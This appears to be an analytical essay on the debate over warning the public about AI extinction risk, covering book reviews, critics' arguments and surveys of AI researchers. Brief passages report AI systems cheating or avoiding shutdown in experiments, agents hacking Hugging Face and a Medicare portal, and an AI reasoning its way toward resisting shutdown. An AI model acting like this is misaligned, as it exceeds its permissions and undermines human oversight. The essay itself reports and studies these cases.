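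The veto can't settle the argument because both theories predicted it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drafter starts out thinking the theory that boldness hurts a bill is four times as likely as the theory that it helps, and that a bill like SB 1047 had a 70 percent chance of failing under either one. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of those two chances, which is 0.7/0.7 = 1. The drafter's odds are still 4 to 1 after the veto, and Soares also keeps his starting odds. To find out which theory was right, someone would have had to write the bolder bill and see what happened to it. Soares accepts that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate" between the two views.

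The two sides were also judging the bill by different standards. In the replies to *A case for courage*, a critic asked which opponents would have come to support a stronger bill, since the companies and investors who lobbied against the weak one surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, not the same one with extra restrictions. He recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warned that this memory could be hindsight. If he did say that, the veto hardly counts against his advice. But the critic thought that even the weak bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, so lowering its chances of passing to improve the conversation would have been a real loss.

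The drafter later softened a little, saying that the endorsements coming in for the book were "slightly breaking" the drafter's picture of the Overton window, but added that boldness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023. The critic in the replies thought the window in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable, which would have happened whether or not advocates were brave. Soares gave more credit to frank advocates and to experiments in which AI systems cheated or avoided shutdown, and said that congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023.

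### Objections from people who share the worry

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agrees that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but he thinks it's a mistake to treat a contested claim as obvious. Listeners then wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or takes them for idiots, and they no longer feel free to say that the claim isn't obvious to them. He tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, such as that AI is a huge deal, and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take our stuff. Shlegeris admits to getting this wrong in a talk meant to invite disagreement.

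Soares replied that he wasn't asking anyone to fake certainty. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and people who put it above 90 percent mostly agree that companies are racing to build something they barely understand. He thinks they get so used to arguing with one another about the probability that they sound hesitant in front of officials, when they could start with what they agree on.

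Shlegeris doubted that this was common, and couldn't think of anyone who spoke to officials without conviction for that reason. Soares said that most people he had seen in such meetings lacked the courage he meant. Neither had counted, so both claims rest on impressions of people they had come across.

Someone who put the risk at 25 percent said it wouldn't be honest for them to say "this is ridiculous and should stop," because they think a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse. They compared such a movement to the Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. If everyone follows the advice to say what they believe, the public will hear a range of probabilities and some disagreement about what to do, and most speakers won't be giving MIRI's message.

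Another reader noticed that the wording changes how much pressure the listener feels, which can make a bold statement more polite than a timid one. Soares's examples of courage are mostly in the first person, such as "I don't think humanity should be doing it." His examples of cowardice include "we can all agree" that terrorists with bioweapons would be bad, a phrasing that leaves the listener little room to disagree.

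That fits the distinction Soares draws. He uses "cowardice" to mean hiding the main problem, whatever the tone, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence annoy people and can cause a backlash. A speaker can tell a senator that the senator needn't agree, explain the danger as they understand it, and offer to cooperate on other things in the meantime.

Some supporters wanted moral condemnation as well as plain warnings. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in the same discussion that advocates should call the people building advanced AI evil and ostracise them, since nobody believes a parent who says their children are in danger but won't denounce the person threatening them. The exchange soon reached comparisons with Nazis. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that such talk gave people like them no reason to engage, and that radicals often hurt their own causes,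 a possibility that researchers study as the radical flank effect. This researcher took the risk from AI very seriously and had already ordered the book. In this case at least, they were put off by the moral condemnation rather than by the claim that everyone might die.

### PauseAI and the protest groups

MIRI leaves protests to others because it doesn't think it would be good at them, but it is glad they happen. One of the groups that organise them is PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI.

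In the replies to *A case for courage*, a former member of PauseAI's global team described a change of mind about recruitment. The original idea was to recruit people for any reason and let them come to care about extinction later, as people who become vegan for the environment often end up caring about animals. But when the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up, and media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The former member now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything the movement does. When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments the company had made at a summit in Seoul, it gave extinction as a main reason to care in its signs, speeches and a comic sketch.

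This agrees with Soares's view that substitute issues don't bring people to the real one. But the former member gave no comparable figures for recruiting with extinction, so we only know that one alternative failed. A newcomer in the same discussion thought instead that people would stare blankly if told that software may take the planet apart, but might become open to the larger danger if they first heard about jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power. The newcomer also feared that the public was worn out by dire warnings it could do nothing about. A PauseAI volunteer answered that ordinary people can do something. The volunteer, who claimed to be very bad at organising, had started a local chapter and had some effect on their federal representative's office.

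### How reviewers received the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), it became a New York Times bestseller, with endorsements from Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Mark Ruffalo. MIRI had expected the book to do better with general readers than with AI experts, but among reviewers the result was closer to the reverse.

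Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, liked the book's honesty. He wrote that people see through advocates who want one thing and argue for another, which is also Soares's point about dilution. Barak (2025), in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mainly objects to the book's "binary" view of the world. The book compares AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings more money but the top one explodes and kills everyone. Barak expects AI to improve gradually and cause progressively larger accidents that people can learn from. Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between failures that engineers can study and a failure that kills them. The book's online supplement illustrates this with a co-worker, Bob. Making Bob the pretend dictator of a town is a poor test of how he would behave as the real dictator of a country,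 since the townspeople can still throw him out. Barak answers that there will be many Bobs, with slowly increasing real power, and that bad intentions would show long before any of them ran a country.

Shlegeris recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to lay readers as the best available explanation of the basic case, though he rejected its thesis. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques. But the authors often drop the condition about today's techniques, as the title does. Shlegeris (2025) points out in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that they would then need to show that nothing people learn or change before superintelligence arrives will make enough difference, and they say almost nothing about this. He also warned that they know little about experimental work on AI and "sometimes come across as blowhards" to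 machine learning researchers.

Ben Goertzel, who has been trying to build human-level AI since the 1990s, concedes in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* that nobody can be certain AI won't cause extinction, but he thinks it is a failure of imagination to conclude from this that everyone will die.

All three rejected the conclusion but thought the argument was worth answering in detail. MIRI therefore had credibility with them without their agreement, which is about as much as it said it needed from experts. But they are not typical researchers. Barak and Shlegeris already work on AI safety, and Goertzel has known Yudkowsky for over 25 years. Researchers who don't take MIRI seriously probably wouldn't have written a review.

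Newspaper and magazine critics were often harsher, and they objected more to the book's manner. Book Marks' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes one review that says the book "reads like a Scientology manual" and another that finds no "evidence-based scientific case" in it. Marcus's *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* attributes the Scientology comparison to the New York Times. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and "low-grade tech analysis", and said that the book's proposal for military strikes on countries that break a ban could itself start a nuclear war.

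The Guardian's critic (2025) was more patient, recalling that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010" but adding that someone can be a serial doom-monger "and still be right". The old prediction somewhat hurt Yudkowsky's credibility with the critic, as Critch and Krueger's worry about crying wolf would suggest, but the critic still considered his argument.

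Critics' opinions also may not match the general public's. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier finds it less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, but says she can't begin to guess whether the ordinary readers it was written for will find it convincing. Surveys at a Harvard event on the book and tests of paid video campaigns are better evidence about those readers than any review.

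Before publication, Soares thought there was a real chance that politicians, journalists and people's neighbours would be taking extinction seriously by the end of 2025. In March 2026 he was a guest on a podcast episode called *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), whose introduction said that everyone else had moved on. That September, a resignation from Anthropic finally brought the subject mass attention.

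## The case against public warnings of extinction

Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted critics as well as supporters. Some critics thought his warning was false. Others said it distracted from harms AI already causes, helped the companies it seemed to accuse, or would lead to bad laws. Articles against "doomers" often combine several of these complaints, but each needs its own evidence and leads to different advice about whom to warn.

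### Pinker, Newport and Ball

A day after several Anthropic employees said that AI might kill billions of people, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build the kind of machine the employees fear. He wrote that nobody knows how to make one, or even whether it's possible, and that enlarging the language models behind today's chatbots won't be nearly enough. The companies expect their models to overcome this limit by programming better versions of themselves. Newport calls that a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s, and says it lets people talk solemnly about science fiction without going into technical details.

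Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, objects to the idea of superintelligence. Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate on 20 September 2026. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), writing that such debates reward zingers and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He praised Alexander's integrity but called most extinction scenarios preposterous, including the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. In his view, people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

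Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that later models will be smarter still, and that nobody has given a good reason for progress to stop just short of human level. He also reviews Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander expected larger models to manage it and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", and by autumn 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

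This record counts against Pinker's forecasts more than against his argument. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, so a proof about fluids doesn't show that a machine could design a weapon without experiments. Alexander points out that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, so ability in one field seems to come with ability in others. This is only a partial answer, because it addresses skill and Pinker's argument is also about information.

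The exchange grew much longer in November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, credits Pinker with calling such odds "moods with decimal points". Robbins also identifies a disagreement that evidence could help settle. Pinker sees AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people make as a safeguard against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand control to the AI.

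Events have contradicted confident claims about what AI can't do. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, in 2026. He has only medium confidence in his own views about where AI is going and thinks anyone with more is "totally crazy". That criticism would apply to Newport and to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

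The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists barely asked where the claim about extinction came from. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10 percent was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the AI industry has spent years teaching people to react this way by promoting a myth of brilliant men who build machines nobody else can understand. He says the real answer to them is to challenge this myth rather than the probabilities. The myth could explain how a false claim spreads, but it doesn't show that Hinton's claim is false.

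If these critics are right, there is no tradeoff between warning the public and keeping credibility with scientists and engineers. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a rise in public pressure counted as a gain. Someone who thinks the warning is false would count it as a loss too, because the public would be frightened of the wrong thing. On Ball's account, the error starts with researchers inside the companies and spreads through credulous journalists to everyone else. It would then be sensible to debate the argument first among people able to find the mistake, and to warn the public only if it holds up.

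Pinker has also suggested that warnings make people give up. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* (in a passage quoted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*), he cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey can't show that warnings caused this attitude, because gloomy people may be more likely both to expect the worst and to agree with that statement.

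Newport, at least, doesn't want people to stop worrying and carry on as before. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Newport blames OpenAI for removing restrictions on the agents to do well on a hacking test that the company considered a step towards superintelligence. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws a similar lesson from an OpenAI agent's breach of a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people.

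Newport therefore favours intervention against the companies. He says the employees' warning was his "last straw", because he thinks people that weird will never act reasonably. He is only one person, but his reaction shows that a warning can lower an expert's respect for the people giving it while increasing the expert's support for rules on their employers.

### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They concluded that "fearmongering narratives" were not constructive. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes and disputes that conclusion. The AI Now Institute, a New York organisation that studies the social consequences of AI, reproduced the editors' two main objections. The first was that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build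 it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The second was that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the conversation, leaving other people out. The institute's director, Amba Kak, told the editors that letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

The word "distraction" doesn't quite describe either objection, because governments could race to build AI and executives could take all the seats at hearings even if voters worried as much as ever about biased algorithms.

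*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) gives a better example of distraction. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that the licences he proposed were "not for what these models are capable of today". He brushed off questions about privacy and copyright, and both parties praised him for being forthright. The White House and the leading developers then agreed on voluntary commitments that applied only to models more powerful than any in use at the time.

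The complaint is also part of a feud among researchers. Häggström (2024) recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who spent a year working on AI safety, used to think "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same thing, but later learned that the two communities "despise each other". Quartz adds that researchers who expect neither salvation nor extinction rarely get a hearing, because their position is much less quotable. When an advocate succeeds with the public, these researchers may see it as the loss of their own audience, whatever they think of the warning.

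Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction stories make ordinary readers care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines with opening text about existential risks, another about immediate harms and another about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups.

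Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings changed among people who had read about extinction. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they ran many tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

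| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
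| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm also rose, though only one rose clearly. The seventh, in the second study, fell by an amount just short of the usual threshold for significance, and could be cited as evidence that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. That drop didn't reappear in the third study, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Even after reading about extinction, people still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes called the extinction stories "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results,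 so she is unlikely to have been hoping to vindicate them.

Warnings of extinction therefore probably don't distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms, but they may still distract institutions. Someone filling in a survey can give every harm a high score, whereas a Senate hearing lasts only a few hours and a newspaper has one front page. Participants also read five headlines once, while *Nature*'s editors were complaining about a debate that had gone on for months. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test legislators or researchers who compete for grants.

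An advocate who accepts the argument can still warn the public about extinction. Also talking about biased algorithms and lost jobs would answer much of the argument, though Nate Soares would probably say that this dilutes the message.

### Advertising and regulatory capture

According to an essay in the science magazine Undark, one reason AI companies warn about the dangers of their own technology is that they sacrifice much less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harms they cause now.

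Alexander (2026) separates three versions of the suspicion that AI companies promote warnings of extinction for their own benefit in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. The companies might be advertising, implying that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for office work. They might want newspapers to write about extinction instead of plagiarism and water use. Or they might want regulatory capture, meaning rules that leave AI to a few big companies with political connections and ban everyone else.

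In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) thinks the marketing of AI began with its name. The scientists who coined the term in a 1955 grant proposal needed a label that would cover a mixed set of projects and appeal to a funder. Bender adds that anyone who speaks earnestly of thinking machines benefits from the science fiction the audience already knows.

By late September 2026 the suspicion had become part of an organised political backlash. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) traces this backlash largely to industry insiders and political groups. That counts against the theory that the warnings are good for business, because people in the industry would then have little reason to attack them. But companies in the industry have different interests, and those that would lose from strict rules could easily resent Anthropic and OpenAI for encouraging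 such rules.

Alexander replies that AI experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and points out that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Some employees risked a lot of money to speak, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who could have lost $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

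This makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the worry. It doesn't show that outsiders are as concerned as company employees, because Alexander doesn't compare concern by employer. Academics can also have company grants or hope for company jobs. Hinton, whom he counts as unaffiliated, worked at Google until he resigned in 2023.

A larger gap is that Alexander's reply addresses who believes the claim, but not the suspicion about why companies repeat it. A toothpaste maker has a commercial reason to warn people about tooth decay, even though dentists who sell no toothpaste agree with the warning.

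Alexander also argues from dates. Dario Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. By 2017 he was working on safety at OpenAI and saying on a podcast that he hoped rival organisations could cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body to prevent an arms race. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

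Amodei can't have made up the fear in 2013 to sell a product that came years later. But people who believed early on that AI could become powerful enough to destroy the world also had an unusually strong reason to start AI companies. Their fear and their financial interest may both come from that belief, and how long they have held it isn't evidence of which one determines what a company says in public now. The story about Brockman supports both sides, since Amodei was plainly worried and a colleague who, by Alexander's account, usually got his way was asking about money.

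Alexander also thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells senators its product might kill everyone gives them a reason to ban it. This objection is stronger against the advertising theory than against the theory of regulatory capture. To judge the regulatory capture theory, someone would have to look at the rules each company lobbies for and work out which of its competitors could afford to follow them.

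Proving that the warnings are sincere may not do much for the companies' reputation either, because the public may then accuse them of recklessness instead of fraud. Buterin says that someone who learns that the builders really believe in the danger and are still going at full speed will naturally wonder whether they are a "death cult". He was disagreeing with Alexander, who opposes having worried employees immediately quit and alert the media and governments. Alexander wants to keep open the option that careful companies race ahead, use their lead to work on safety, and release the result at the last possible moment. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as the openly domineering plans of people who just want to win.

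Doubts about corporate motives are a reason to discount Amodei but not Bengio, so they matter more for choosing who should speak than for choosing an audience. They probably count most with the public, which often has to judge the speaker because it can't check the argument. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) distinguishes among Coxon's claims more carefully than most broadcasters did. Marcus accepts Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, as a witness to what people there think, and defends him against false stories about his career. But Marcus rejects the prediction that humanity might be gone in five years, and thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse.

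### Policy for a slower transformation

Rules can favour large companies even when nobody intends them to. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. O'Shaughnessy had expected licences for training advanced models to have a similar effect, because small firms and open-source developers would struggle to get them. He also feared that belief in imminent superintelligence would push the US towards more extreme restrictions on China's access to chips, and would move decisions about AI to places like the National Security Council, where civil rights groups are not represented. In his view, MIRI's hope of persuading national security advisers would contribute to these problems.

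Some of O'Shaughnessy's doubts about superintelligence have become less convincing. In 2023 he cited self-driving cars as an example of massive investments that had yet to pay off. In 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan complained in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people resist such cars even though they are safer than human drivers.

Kapoor and colleagues object to the focus on superintelligence even though they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think the slower pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI changes society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Two of them had developed this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity as a "normal" technology. Kapoor and colleagues say many heads of AI companies ignore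 bottlenecks like clinical trials, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics when they treat slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe.

They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central. For example, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a person or an escaped AI.

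They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This result is compatible with the proofs that impressed Alexander and Buterin, because anyone with a proof checker can verify a proof. But it makes it harder to infer from those proofs that AI will soon run its own research.

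MIRI could answer that resilience is useless against something much cleverer than the people defending the hospital, and that an AI able to bypass human organisations needn't wait for them to change. The disagreement depends on whether slow institutions would also hold back a superintelligence. Proof that Coxon was sincere, or that academics share his fears, does little to settle that question.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, winning over both the public and researchers could make matters worse. A public that demanded only a halt would neglect resilience, and researchers' support would make it more likely to succeed. An advocate could answer this objection by asking for resilience as well as a slowdown, without saying any less about extinction. MIRI's strategy rules this out because it aims solely at a shutdown.

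## What AI researchers believe and what has changed their minds

It is unclear how many researchers would support a halt. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That total includes people who would settle for a slowdown, which MIRI would regard as a failure. Surveys about the risk itself go back more than a decade and seem to contradict one another. In some, close to half of researchers see a real chance of catastrophe, while in another only 3 percent name it as their greatest worry.

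### Asking for a probability

Katja Grace leads the longest-running series of surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, the research project she runs, reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024 in its summary *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2016 survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at a leading conference the year before, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, so about a fifth of them replied. In 2023 Grace's team wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, and 15 percent responded.

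The 2023 survey invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that nearly all respondents answered two questions about disaster. One was about "extremely bad outcomes", with human extinction as the example. Grace's team randomly assigned three versions of the other, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

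| What respondents gave a probability for | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction | 5% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% |

The last row is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Different people answered each version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, and the estimate is rough if changing a few words can double it.

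The median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares chatbots' answers to the general version of the question with those of 1,321 researchers. The researchers' median was 5 percent, but their mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. The middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, presented the median as a shared conclusion and left out disempowerment, which respondents could include in their estimates.

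Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to AI leading to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to something extremely bad.

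Scott Alexander says that more than half of respondents to the 2024 survey gave a probability of at least 10 percent, which would put the median at 10 percent or higher. If he means the general question, the median has at least doubled since 2023. If he means the question about losing control, it may not have changed, because half of respondents already gave at least 10 percent in 2023.

### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

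Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers were uneasy about how the survey framed its questions and about its funding links to effective altruism. Grace answers that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the survey's funding went to paying respondents, so that people who would otherwise ignore the invitation would reply. She thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to put it back. This answers the charge of dishonesty well. But people who worry about extinction are also the most likely to run a survey that asks about it, and that influences the research even if they are honest.

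A more serious problem is that 85 percent of the people invited in 2023 didn't respond. As an invented example, suppose researchers who would give at least 10 percent were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. If 40 percent of respondents gave that answer, only about 18 percent of the whole profession would.

Grace has a strong reply for the median. Her team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and she looked separately at those who said the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. These respondents are unlikely to have filled in the survey out of fear of extinction, and their median was also 5 percent. Only about 10 percent of all respondents called the subject a particular interest. The reply is weaker for the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent, since extra worried people could raise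 that share without moving the median.

Other suspected sources of bias matter little. About 95 percent of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Even if the people who left or skipped those questions were the least worried, the median answer would still be 5 percent. In 2022 Grace also sent invitations under different names and logos, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. This was not a careful experiment, but she thinks she would have noticed if MIRI's logo had made people notably more likely to take part.

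Another objection is that people aren't used to thinking about tiny probabilities and may type 5 percent when they mean something far smaller. In one experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, estimates of the chance of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when participants saw examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001 percent would type 0 or 1, and that respondents who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. The first reply assumes that people have a number in mind before they are asked for one. The second is better, because this mistake should shrink as people become more familiar with the question.

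Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. In 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation being possible only by 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to reconcile with machines that can do every task better than humans. She also accepts that many respondents may have had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind. Her defense of the survey is modest. She says it disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which requires respondents to have answered sincerely but doesn't require their forecasts to be accurate.

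### Asking for one worry

A team at University College London thinks that asking researchers for probabilities is the wrong approach, because it treats them as if they can see the future. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the team instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June 2024 they began emailing 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large online repository since 2020. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, including 3,718 written answers to this question. They sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each.

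| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4 percent for existential risk is low, but no worry was common, and the figure also depends on how the team drew its categories. Answers about humans gradually losing their agency to AI went under disempowerment, and answers about handing high-stakes decisions to an AI with the wrong goals went under alignment and control. The last five rows add up to 12 percent. Some answers may appear in more than one row, and not everyone who mentioned advanced AI feared a catastrophe, so the true share with a worry of this kind is smaller, though it could still be well above 3 percent. O'Donovan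 and colleagues did combine four categories about how people use AI, and found that nearly a quarter of answers fell into at least one of them.

More researchers worried most about hype than about existential risk, and the two groups tended to differ on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most intellectual work, is inevitable. About half of the researchers agreed that it is. Of these, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2 percent about hype. Among the rest, 1 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment and 10 percent about hype. Many in this second group will hear a warning about superintelligence as more hype.

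A low response rate weakens this survey even more than Grace's. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 percent, which includes everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from only about 4 percent of the people they invited, whereas 14 percent of those invited to Grace's 2023 AI Impacts survey reached its last question. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and warn that people who enjoy answering such questions may not be typical, but they don't say which way this would skew the results.

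### A survey of familiarity

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with several technical terms. About 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone could think that a 2 percent risk deserves attention and that people who say 50 percent are exaggerating.

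Field also asked about instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. A robot with the goal of fetching coffee can't do so if someone has turned it off, so it has a reason to avoid being turned off even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Field writes in his summary that 21 percent of experts had heard of the idea, but his detailed results show that 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Others knew a little about it, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

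People who knew more about AI safety research were less sceptical of the risk. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

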